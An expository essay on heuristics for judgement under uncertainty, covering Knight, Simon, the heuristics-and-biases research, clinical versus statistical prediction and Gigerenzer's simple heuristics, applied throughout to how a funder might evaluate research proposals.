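# Heuristics for judgement under uncertainty and their use in evaluating scientific research

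## What a heuristic is, and what judging research asks for

A heuristic is a simple rule for reaching a judgement from part of the available information. Doctors, investors and shoppers use heuristics, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how far to trust them. Some hold that heuristics mainly lead people into error, some that they serve people well when not everything can be calculated, and some that they approximate fuller statistical reasoning. Scientists also use heuristics to judge each other's work, as when a reader believes a study because its sample is large or a hiring committee counts a candidate's papers.

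A funder has 200 applications and money for 20. The criterion is what the funder wants to know about each application, such as whether the project will produce a finding that recurs when somebody repeats the work. The funder cannot observe the criterion in advance, but can observe cues, which are signs that may go along with it, such as how many people the applicant plans to study, whether a pilot study exists, or how much the applicant has published. Some cues deserve more trust than others, and the usual measure is cue validity, which is how often a cue points the right way when it distinguishes between the options. Suppose the funder goes back over old grants and finds 100 pairs in which only one project's finding recurred and only one project had a pilot study. If the project with the pilot was the one whose finding recurred in 65 of those pairs, the cue has a validity of 65 per cent,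 compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Pairs in which both projects had a pilot, or neither did, are not counted, so a cue can have a high validity and still be no help with most decisions.

A heuristic for this funder might be to discard every application without a pilot study, then fund the 20 with the largest planned samples. This ignores the publication record and most of what the applicants wrote. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore part of the information, and treat how well they work as an empirical question. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, agree that the question is empirical, but they define heuristics as producing decisions that are "accurate and robust under conditions of uncertainty". The first definition is more useful because under the second, a rule that did badly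 would not count as a heuristic. Psychologists have specified many heuristics precisely enough to test, including take-the-best (decide on the most valid cue that tells two options apart), tallying (count the cues in favour) and the fast-and-frugal tree (a short list of yes-or-no questions).

### Risk, uncertainty and the limits of calculation

The alternative to using a heuristic is to list every possible result of every project, attach a probability and a value to each, and fund the set with the highest expected value. Whether a funder can do this depends on what it knows. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty that later writers have used. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either because they can calculate it, as with dice, or because they have records, as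 insurers do. Under uncertainty, they cannot form such a group because the situation "is in a high degree unique". Knight's best example of uncertainty was forming opinions about the future course of events, which fairly describes what a funding panel does.

Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. When one person makes many judgements, the effects of luck tend to cancel out and the quality of that person's judgement begins to show, though nobody can cleanly separate skill from luck. A funder with twenty years of records is in this middle position. It may know that a third of its grants for new instruments failed, but not whether a proposed instrument that nobody has ever built is similar enough to the earlier ones for that rate to apply.

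Neth and Gigerenzer define uncertainty more broadly, to include cases in which people do not know all the options or consequences. They assign logic to certainty, probability theory and statistics to risk, and heuristics to uncertainty. Many statisticians and economists would reject this division. A Bayesian expresses every degree of belief as a probability and revises it as evidence comes in, so does not need a known frequency. Even Knight remarked that people making a single decision feel about their own estimate much as they would about any other probability.

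The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), whose *The Foundations of Statistics* first appeared in 1954 and gave Bayesian decision theory its standard form, was more cautious than many of his followers. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took the first to its extreme would have to choose one detailed policy for their whole life, considering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is too big for human beings, and said that the proverb could not be followed this fully even for a picnic or a game of chess. Neth and Gigerenzer cite the picnic as proof that probability theory stops applying where unexpected things may happen, but Savage expressly set aside the worry that things might not go as planned. In chess, the rules fix every legal move, so no unknown option can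 turn up, yet nobody can think the whole game through. Savage's remedy was to cut the problem down to a "small world" in which one can look before leaping, but he had no general rule for choosing that world and relied on judgement and experience.

So calculation can fail because the decision-maker lacks knowledge or computing capacity, and the funder may lack both. If each project's value is independent of the others, the funder only has to rank the 200 applications and take the top 20. If projects duplicate or support one another, it has to compare whole sets, and there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 projects from 200.

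Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, started from these limits in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economists had assumed that people have extensive knowledge, a stable order of preferences and the skill to compute the best option. Simon found no evidence that people do such computations in choices of any complexity, and wanted an account of rationality that fitted the information and computing power they have. This is called bounded rationality. Simon tried it out on two chess positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for clearly won positions and then for moves that lead to them, Simon reduced the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

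The same idea leads to the heuristic known as satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level, looks at the options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"* (Brown, 2004) traces the concept to Simon's *Administrative Behavior* of 1947. Simon's example in 1955 was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. It seems irrational for the seller to treat $16,000 and $25,000 alike, since $25,000 is better. Simon replied that the offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also replied that if extra money matters less and less, the seller loses little by sorting prices into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

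A funder that takes applications all year round is in the seller's position, and could sensibly fund each one that meets its standard until the money runs out. But a funder that has all 200 applications at once could do better by reading them all. If it funded the first 20 that met its standard, the order of the pile would decide which ones got the money. The second reply is even weaker for research. If a few projects carry most of the value, a funder that settles for good enough projects may miss most of it.

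According to Neth and Gigerenzer, Simon saw heuristics as the only workable option and never as an inferior one. But in his 1955 article he describes human attempts at rationality as at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the ideal, which is one reason why psychologists who think poorly of heuristics can also cite him in support.

### Two standards for a good judgement

Suppose a referee puts the chance that project A succeeds at 30 per cent, the chance that B succeeds at 20 per cent, and the chance that both succeed at 25 per cent. These estimates cannot all be right, because the chance that both succeed cannot be higher than the chance that B does. The error can be found before either project is finished. The estimates fail the standard of coherence, which requires judgements to be consistent with one another and with the rules of logic and probability.

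A second referee gives probabilities of 90 per cent for A, 80 for B and 72 for both. These numbers are coherent, but if the referee keeps giving similar probabilities to projects that mostly fail, the numbers are badly wrong by the standard of correspondence, under which a good judgement is one that matches the facts. Polonioli (2015) recounts in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction* that the psychologist Kenneth Hammond introduced the terms coherence and correspondence into the study of judgement. Hammond argued that researchers reach opposite verdicts on human competence partly because they apply different standards. Those who catalogue biases have mostly compared people's answers with logic and probability and report failure, while those who defend simple heuristics have mostly compared answers with the world and report success.

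The two standards are loosely connected. If a person's beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them must be false, but the contradiction does not show which. A referee whose percentages are inconsistent with each other may still rank the right projects highest, which would be enough for a funder who only needs a ranking. However, assessing correspondence requires an outcome to compare the judgement with.

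### Fitting past cases and predicting new ones

Even a funder that knows how its past grants turned out can draw the wrong lesson from them. Suppose it has records of 20 old grants, ten that held up and ten that did not, and looks for a rule by checking 50 features of the applications. None of the features, such as the month of submission or a colon in the title, has anything to do with success, so each is no better a guide than a coin toss. The chance is still nearly nine in ten that at least one of them will sort 15 or more of the old grants correctly. A rule based on that feature would fit the old grants well but be right only about half the time on next year's.

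This is overfitting, which means fitting a model to the accidents of past cases so that it predicts new cases worse. The more features and conditions a funder adds to its rule, the more accidents the rule can capture, so a funder that leaves information out may predict better. The funder can avoid deceiving itself by measuring out-of-sample accuracy, meaning accuracy on cases that played no part in building the rule. It might build its rule on the older half of its grants and test it on the newer half. Splitting by date is a harder test than splitting at random, because fields change and applicants learn what a funder likes. The 65 per cent validity of the pilot-study cue was also calculated from past cases, so it may be partly due to luck, which the funder can check on new pairs.

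### Four meanings of "research quality"

This assumes that the funder knows its criterion. Langfeldt and Steffy (2025), in *The plurality and contexts of research quality notions*, observe that people in research policy often treat quality as a single thing and seldom examine it. Their large survey of researchers found both common ground and differences between disciplines, and answers also varied with the kind of organisation researchers worked in and how much contact they had with clients and practitioners. Langfeldt and colleagues (2019) had earlier drawn on writers such as the philosopher Michael Polanyi to identify originality, plausibility, and value or usefulness as three attributes of good research. To test a heuristic, it helps to divide quality differently, by when the answer becomes known. "This is good research" can mean that the finding is true, that the method is sound, that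 the work matters, or that the person or project is promising.

Of the questions a judge of research faces, whether a finding is true comes closest to having a definite answer. In mathematics, a checked proof settles it. In experimental science, the usual test is replication, a new study that repeats an earlier one to see whether its finding recurs. A replication may come soon, late or never, and its result is not final. It can miss a real effect through bad luck or too small a sample, and it can reproduce the flaw that misled the first team. Still, its result does not depend on the judge's opinion, and it can prove a forecast wrong. Replications also supply something like the group of instances that Knight required for risk. If 100 comparable findings have been tested and half of them recurred, a funder can start from an estimate of 50% for the next one.

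A reader who knows the field can judge the soundness of a study's methods immediately, for example by checking whether the sample was large enough or whether the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, provided that they reported what they did. If two experts disagree about whether a control group was adequate, however, no later event will settle the question, and they can appeal only to arguments and the shared norms of their field. A sound method also does not guarantee a true result. A well-run test with a false-positive rate of five per cent will report an effect in about one in twenty cases where none exists. Soundness can therefore be a criterion in its own right or a cue to whether a result is true, and its validity can be measured against replications only when it is used as a cue.

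There is no fixed date by which a result's importance can be judged. Other scientists may build on it next year or in forty years, or build on it and then abandon it, and people who agree on all of that can still disagree about whether it mattered. Citation counts are available within a few years, but they are cues to importance, and an evaluator who treats them as the criterion has replaced a hard question with an easy one. In *Opium in science and society*, an attack on the thoughtless use of such numbers, Julian Marewski and Lutz Bornmann (2018) argue that many judgements about scientists and their output will never be "testable by external standards". They conclude that evaluators should rely on informed human judgement, with heuristics to help. But their argument also weakens the case for heuristics, because the defence of simple heuristics depends on showing that they lead to accurate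 judgements, and nobody can show that for any method where no external standard exists.

Promise is a forecast that a project may yield a true finding or an important one, so it is judged by the criteria of those other meanings. A promising project can fail without the panel having misjudged it, and the panel's skill can only appear over many decisions, as Knight said of judgement generally. Even with better records, the funder cannot tell whether it turned down something better. It will learn what became of the 20 projects it funded, but of the other 180, some will find money elsewhere and most may never happen.

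## The view that heuristics lead judgement into systematic error

A funder that never finds out what happened to the projects it rejected learns little from experience, so much depends on how good its members' intuitions already are. In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began publishing experiments in which people's intuitions about probability went wrong in predictable ways. Training in statistics only partly protected against these errors. Psychologists call this line of research "heuristics and biases".

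Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, where they compared heuristics with the way people judge distance by sight. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so sharpness is a fair cue to distance, but people who rely on it overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. Tversky and Kahneman thought the heuristics people use to judge probability were "quite useful" in the same way, and set out to find where they fail. Because most people err in the same direction, averaging more people's answers does not remove the error.

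### Representativeness, availability and anchoring

Someone who relies on representativeness judges how likely a thing is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each described an engineer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another that these numbers were reversed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the odds in the pool multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups had the same evidence, so the first group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the second group's, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. Without a sketch, they used the proportions correctly, answering 70 and 30 per cent. But when they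 read about "Dick", a capable and well-liked man whose description contained no information about his profession, both groups answered 50 per cent.

A funding panel can make the same mistake. Suppose that one in ten projects of a certain kind succeeds, and that an impressive application is three times as common among the successes as among the failures. A project with an impressive application then has a 25 per cent chance of success (odds of 3 to 9), however much the application resembles the successful ones the panel remembers. Tversky and Kahneman also described a study relevant to judging promise. Participants read accounts of a trainee teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson against those of other trainees, and others predicted how the trainee would rank as a teacher five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, but they should have been much closer to the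 average because one lesson is weak evidence of how someone will teach five years later.

People who rely on availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. The experimenters chose these five from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first. For most consonants, ease of recall would not have misled people. The experiment shows that people use the heuristic, but not how often it fails. A panel member who thinks of famous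 discoveries that began as wild proposals is also relying on availability, and few people remember the wild proposals that failed.

Anchoring means starting from an initial number and adjusting too little. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

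Tversky and Kahneman used anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that a plan with many steps will succeed. In another study, most participants preferred a bet with a 48 per cent chance of winning, drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, to a single draw with a 50 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people started from the 90 per cent and did not adjust down far enough. A research project with seven stages, each 90 per cent likely to work, also has less than an even chance of succeeding.

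### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) explained several heuristics by one mechanism, which they called attribute substitution. When people have to assess one attribute of something, the target, they instead assess another that comes to mind more readily, often without noticing the switch. With representativeness, they judge resemblance instead of probability.

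The clearest evidence came from a 1973 experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., described in a short sketch as intelligent, orderly, rather dull and uninterested in people. One group of participants estimated what share of graduate students were in each of nine fields. Another ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in them. The experimenters warned a third group, graduate students in psychology, that the sketch rested on personality tests of doubtful validity, then asked them to rank the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. Because the sketch was such weak evidence, these likelihood rankings should have stayed close to the estimated shares. Instead, they had a correlation of 0.98 with the resemblance rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, and −0.63 with the estimated shares. The second correlation was negative because the experimenters had written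 the sketch to fit the less popular fields.

The same design could be used to test a funding panel. Half the members would rate how likely each project's finding is to recur, and half would rate how interesting it is. If the two sets of ratings were nearly identical, the first half might have been rating interest too. But a close match would not prove this, because interesting findings might really be more likely to recur. The Tom W. experiment avoided this problem because the experimenters deliberately made resemblance a poor cue. A test of a funding panel would have to compare the ratings with actual replications.

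Attribute substitution also covers cases that do not involve probability, and on this account people use heuristics unintentionally. A rule such as "fund nothing without a pilot study" is different because the funder chooses it knowingly and can check it against past grants.

### What researchers expected of a small study

Most participants in these experiments were students with no stake in the questions. For *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) had already put questions about research to researchers, at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. In one question, the researchers had to imagine that they had tested 20 people, obtained a significant result that confirmed their theory (z = 2.23), and now had reason to test 10 more. They then estimated the probability that these 10, taken separately, would give a significant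 result on a one-tailed test.

The median answer was 85 per cent. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40 and 60 per cent, the range that contains the defensible answer.

The value z is the average effect, in units of the standard deviation between people, multiplied by the square root of the number of people. So z = 2.23 with 20 people means an average effect of 2.23/√20, or about 0.50 standard deviations. If this is exactly the true effect, the expected z with 10 people is 0.50 × √10, or 1.58. A one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level requires a z of 1.645. Results vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of a z above 1.645 is 47.3 per cent.

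The true effect is not known exactly, however, because the first 20 people were only a sample. A Bayesian who initially favours no effect size allows for this by widening the scatter from 1 to √1.5, or about 1.22, and gets 47.8 per cent. Someone who already doubted the theory should give a lower figure. If the true effect is only half as large as the observed effect, the chance is about 20 per cent.

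A researcher with great faith in the theory could defend 85 per cent only by assuming a true effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, 70 per cent larger than the one the study measured. A researcher who accepts the measured effect would need to test about 29 people, more than the original study did, to have an 85 per cent chance of success.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the high answers by a belief that a small sample closely resembles the population it comes from. They called this the law of small numbers, a play on the law of large numbers, which guarantees such resemblance only for very large samples. They illustrated a related belief with a group of 50 children drawn from a population whose average IQ is 100. If the first child tested scores 150, the expected average for the whole group is 101, since the other 49 should still average 100. Many people say 100, as though low scores had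 to turn up to cancel the high one. In fact the high score stays in the total, and its effect on the average shrinks as more children are tested.

The remaining questions were about what researchers do when a replication disappoints. Tversky and Kahneman described a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and found one surprising, highly significant result among many comparisons, with t = 2.70 (t is a close relative of z for small samples). Of 75 respondents, 66 recommended a replication before publishing, and the median advice was to use 20 animals. If the second sample had the same mean and variance as the first, its t would be 1.88, and the student's chance of a significant result is only slightly better than even. Tversky and Kahneman then asked respondents to suppose that the student had run the 20 animals and obtained t = 1.24, in the same direction but not significant. The most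 popular advice, from 30 of 77 people, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. But the difference was well within what chance produces (t = 0.53), so it needed no further explanation.

In another question, an investigator reported t = 2.46 with 15 subjects, and a second investigator repeated the study with 15 more. Most respondents would have called a second result of t = 1.70 a failure to replicate. But pooling the two sets of data gives a t of about 3.00, which is stronger evidence than the original study alone. Most respondents would therefore have counted the second set of data against the finding, though the same data would have strengthened it as part of the first study.

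Respondents also considered a study of 100 people in which 27 out of 190 correlations were significant, and estimated how many of the 27 would be significant again if the study were repeated with 40 people. Their median answer was 18. Tversky and Kahneman thought 8 to 10 was a generous estimate. A correlation needs to be about 0.31 to reach significance with 40 people, and 0.31 was the average of the 27, so about half would not be significant for that reason alone. Chance had probably also inflated the correlations that were significant in the first study, so even fewer would be significant in the second.

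The respondents were small groups attending two conferences, and Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that they represented psychologists in general. They also had no money or reputation at stake when they answered the questionnaire. But psychologists designed their studies in ways consistent with these answers. In 1962 the statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen reviewed a volume of a leading journal and computed each study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The average was 48 per cent for effects of medium size. A researcher might expect a correlation of 0.35, find in a table that such a correlation is significant with 33 people, and test 33 people. If the true correlation is 0.35, the study's power is about 50 per cent, because the correlation in the sample is about as likely to fall below 0.35 as above it.

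This affects anyone who uses replication to judge whether a finding is true. If a funder counts a finding as failed whenever a repeat study is not significant, and the repeat studies have 48 per cent power, it will record more than half of the true findings as failures. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that experience would correct the belief, because researchers can always find a cause for a discrepancy and so seldom attribute it to chance. They recommended computing power before running a study and reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes along with significance.

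### A fixed formula in place of an overall impression

Computation can also replace intuition when a judge has several cues to combine. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for this in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions about people, such as how a patient or a student would fare, with those from a statistical rule. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies on a wide range of subjects in their 1996 paper *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

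The advantage of mechanical over clinical prediction is usually modest. In the full meta-analysis of the 136 studies, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the two methods often did equally well. Clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl gave a lower figure, no more than 5 per cent, in a later preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reported only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. When the two methods are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if the experts' time is expensive.

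Meehl's rules mostly used weights that statisticians had fitted to past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the weights hardly matter. Its main example came from a 1971 article about the psychology department at the University of Oregon. In 1969, faculty rated 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from "dropped out" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's average rating of the applicants correlated at 0.19 with these later ratings. A regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases, used three cues: entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Its correlation was 0.38 on students not used to set the weights. Giving the three cues equal weight raised the correlation to 0.48.

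Equal weighting, which is close to tallying, takes two steps. The first is to put the cues on a common scale, because a test score in the hundreds would otherwise outweigh a grade between 3 and 4. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 is two standard deviations above average on the test and one below on grades. Another, with 680 and 3.7, is 0.6 above on the test and one above on grades. The second step is to add these values, which gives totals of 1.0 and 1.6, so the second applicant ranks higher.

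Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had made similar comparisons in other studies. These are the correlations with the outcome in the four that concerned people:

| What was predicted | Judges | Statistical model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
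| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes and Corrigan chose the size of each weight at random but made sure that each cue counted in the right direction, and the resulting models beat the judges in all four studies. Regression clearly beat equal weights only in the psychiatric study, where the weights could be estimated from 861 patients.

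Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

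The admissions example is weaker than it looks, because only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use. With 23 cases, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with true values from about −0.24 to 0.56, a range that includes the formula's 0.48. Treating this one study as proof of a gap between 0.19 and 0.48 would be an example of belief in the law of small numbers. The committee had also chosen whom to admit, so the applicants it rated lowest are missing from the data, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation. The case for formulas depends on the many other studies that reached the same conclusion.

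The second column of figures shows that a statistical model of a judge does better than the judge. Psychologists build such a model by finding the weights that best reproduce the judge's own ratings, so it contains nothing the judge did not supply. It does better because, unlike the judge, it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Kahneman returned to the inconsistency of judges in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which defines noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In an insurance company they studied, two underwriters who priced the same case typically differed by 55 per cent, whereas the company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

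The average squared error of a set of judgements equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the noise. Suppose that a project's true chance of success is 40 per cent and three referees say 50, 60 and 70. Their average is 60, so the bias is 20 points and its square is 400. The variance around 60 is about 67. The sum, about 467, is also the average of the three squared errors, 100, 400 and 900. Averaging the estimates of many referees reduces the noise but not the bias. A formula gives one answer per case, so it has no noise of this kind, but it can still be biased. Peer reviewers differ widely over the same work, so research evaluation has plenty of noise to remove.

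In nearly all of these studies, the judge and the formula worked from the same few numerical cues. A referee, however, reads a whole proposal and may notice that the central experiment is impossible, which a publication count would not reveal. A formula that misses something obvious also loses people's trust. Dawes recalled that a veterans' hospital stopped using a proven diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although the clinicians who replaced it had never been shown to make fewer errors.

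Dawes recommended equal weights even where nobody can measure the criterion, so long as people agree on which cues matter and whether each counts for or against. In 1974 officials in Denver were arguing over which bullet the police should use. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do and asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on each point, then weighted the points equally. The top-scoring bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the one in use and less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. A funding panel could divide its work in the same way, with specialists rating soundness and the funder deciding how much weight to give soundness relative to importance. The procedure would be consistent and open, but its accuracy would remain unknown.

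### Gigerenzer's objections and the reply

Gerd Gigerenzer, who later became the best-known defender of simple heuristics, criticised the whole programme in the 1990s. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. On the frequentist view, a probability is a proportion in a long series of similar events, so a single event does not have one. On this view, there is no correct probability that one particular man is an engineer, and people who give an odd answer have broken no rule.

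The dispute centred on the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. In one version, 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", which must be wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many of 100 people who fit the description were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the proportion making the mistake fell from 91 to 22 per cent. Gigerenzer took such results as a sign that people reason well with frequencies but make mistakes with single-event probabilities. Some people may also take "bank teller", next to the longer phrase, to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and so answer a different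 but sensible question.

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, added that labels such as representativeness "explain everything and nothing". A gambler who expects black after five reds at roulette is said to be using representativeness, because a mixed sequence looks more typical of a fair wheel. A basketball fan who expects a player to score again after five baskets in a row is said to be using it too, because the run looks typical of a player in form. If the label fits both predictions, it cannot be used to predict which one a person will make. This objection is strong, and the theory of attribute substitution only partly answers it. The Tom W. experiment measured resemblance separately from probability, so its results could have contradicted the theory, but the theory does not specify which easy question will replace the hard one in a new case.

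Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that Gigerenzer had misdescribed their views and that they had never claimed people always reason badly. They had reported in 1983 that asking for a count out of 100 reduced the conjunction error, from 65 to 25 per cent in one question. But the error sometimes persisted when people judged frequencies. People asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing" gave far higher estimates than people asked how many have "n" as the sixth letter, although every word in the first group is also in the second. On single events, Kahneman and Tversky argued that a patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not one can put a number on either, and that most people would call it a mistake to deny this. Gigerenzer answered that the issue had never been whether frequencies make every illusion vanish, and that his own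 models predicted when frequency judgements would be accurate.

*Ending the Rationality Wars*, by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, argues that much of the conflict disappears once each side's central claims are separated from its rhetoric. Neither side's main results imply that people are hopelessly irrational or that they hardly ever err. The two sides still disagree about standards, including whether probability theory applies to single events, and about how precise an explanation has to be.

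The frequency objection matters less for judging research than it might seem. The question about 10 more subjects can be answered with a frequency, the share of researchers in that position who would get a significant result if they tested 10 more people. Participants in the letter and wheel of fortune experiments also judged proportions. When a panel is judging a unique project, Gigerenzer's evidence suggests asking how many out of 100 similar projects would succeed, a simple change that Kahneman and Tversky had no reason to oppose.

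### Which effects have held up

Anchoring has the strongest replication record. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects in 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. Anchoring appeared in all four questions that tested for it, and more strongly than in the original study. Results for the conjunction error are more mixed. In 2021 Subramanya Chandrashekar, Gilad Feldman and colleagues asked about 1,000 people to estimate frequencies, and found the error again with Linda but not with James, another character from earlier research.

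Other effects turned out weaker than the first experiments suggested. Later work on base rates, the general proportions that people ignored when they read about Dick, has mostly found that people give them some weight, though often too little. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer contradicted the letter experiment in 1998, reporting that people's estimates of where letters occur broadly followed the true frequencies, with no general preference for first place.

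The belief in the law of small numbers has persisted in experiments that paid people for good answers. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) found that participants exaggerated how often short runs of coin flips would split evenly between heads and tails. The same participants underestimated how closely large samples would match the true proportion. A reader who has both biases will trust a study of 20 people too much and a study of 2,000 too little, and so will give sample size too little weight when judging research.

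## The view that simple heuristics are the right tools under uncertainty

Gigerenzer also proposed an alternative to the theory he attacked. He led a research group in Germany, the Center for Adaptive Behavior and Cognition (ABC), which wrote heuristics as exact procedures and measured how often they gave the right answer. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) summarises the group's first book. It argues that people make many judgements with simple rules, and that these rules can match or beat complex methods when people have little time or knowledge.

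The group argues that people have a collection of special-purpose rules, the adaptive toolbox, and use different rules for different tasks, as a mechanic uses different tools. The toolbox includes satisficing, copying what most of one's peers do, and catching a ball by watching it and moving so that the angle of gaze stays constant.

Most of these rules have the same three building blocks. A search rule sets which information a person looks at and in what order, a stopping rule sets when they stop looking, and a decision rule turns what they have found into a judgement. People can recombine the blocks. For example, Neth and Gigerenzer describe a merger of satisficing and tallying, in which a person takes the first option that meets a certain number of criteria. A funder that accepts applications all year could use this rule by funding each application that meets at least four of its six criteria.

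No rule in the toolbox works everywhere. The group uses the term ecological rationality for the fit between a rule and the environment in which people use it. The idea comes from Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task and the person's mental capacities. Todd and Gigerenzer complain that psychologists have studied the capacities and mostly neglected the tasks.

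Todd and Gigerenzer argue that calculating when to stop looking for information can take more knowledge than solving the original problem. An economist might make this calculation by comparing the benefit of each further piece of information with the time and money needed to get it. Before ordering another referee's report, a funder would then have to know what the report might conclude, how likely each conclusion is, and how much each would improve the decision. Someone who stops at the first cue that favours one project skips this calculation and assumes that further cues would seldom help.

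### Four rules, step by step

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) sets out the first three of these rules, which are for choosing between two options. The fourth puts a single case into one of two classes.

| Rule | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition heuristic | Ask whether you recognise each option | Immediately | If you recognise only one, choose it |
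| Take-the-best | Compare the options on one cue at a time, the most valid first | At the first cue that favours one option | Choose that option, or guess if no cue favours either |
| Tallying | Check every cue, in any order | When no cues are left | Choose the option with more cues in its favour, or guess if they tie |
| Fast-and-frugal tree | Ask yes-or-no questions in a fixed order | At the first answer that leads to an exit | Put the case in the class at that exit |

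The recognition heuristic relies on ignorance. It picks the option a person has heard of over one they have not, so it cannot help someone who has heard of both. Neth and Gigerenzer report that about 60 per cent of a sample of Americans correctly said that Detroit has more inhabitants than Milwaukee, compared with 80 to 90 per cent of British or German people, many of whom had heard only of Detroit. The rule works when people hear more often about things that score higher on whatever is being judged, as they do with larger cities.

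Readers of research also rely on name recognition. A colleague told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he does not buy a book on a great topic if he has never heard of its author, and does not even read it if he recognises few names in its references. This rule makes sense only if good authors become known more often than bad ones, and a good author who is new will always fail it.

The original form of take-the-best starts with recognition and goes on to other cues only if the person recognises both options. A cue favours an option if that option has the feature and the other either lacks it or is not known to have it. Once a cue favours one option, no number of weaker cues can reverse the choice.

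Take-the-best and tallying can lead to different choices. Suppose that exactly one of two projects, A and B, will produce a finding that recurs. The funder has four cues: a pilot study (validity 65 per cent), a large planned sample (62), an analysis plan fixed in advance (60) and experience with the method (58). Project A has only the pilot study, and project B has only the other three. A funder using take-the-best looks at the first cue, stops, and chooses A. A funder using tallying counts three cues for B and one for A, and chooses B.

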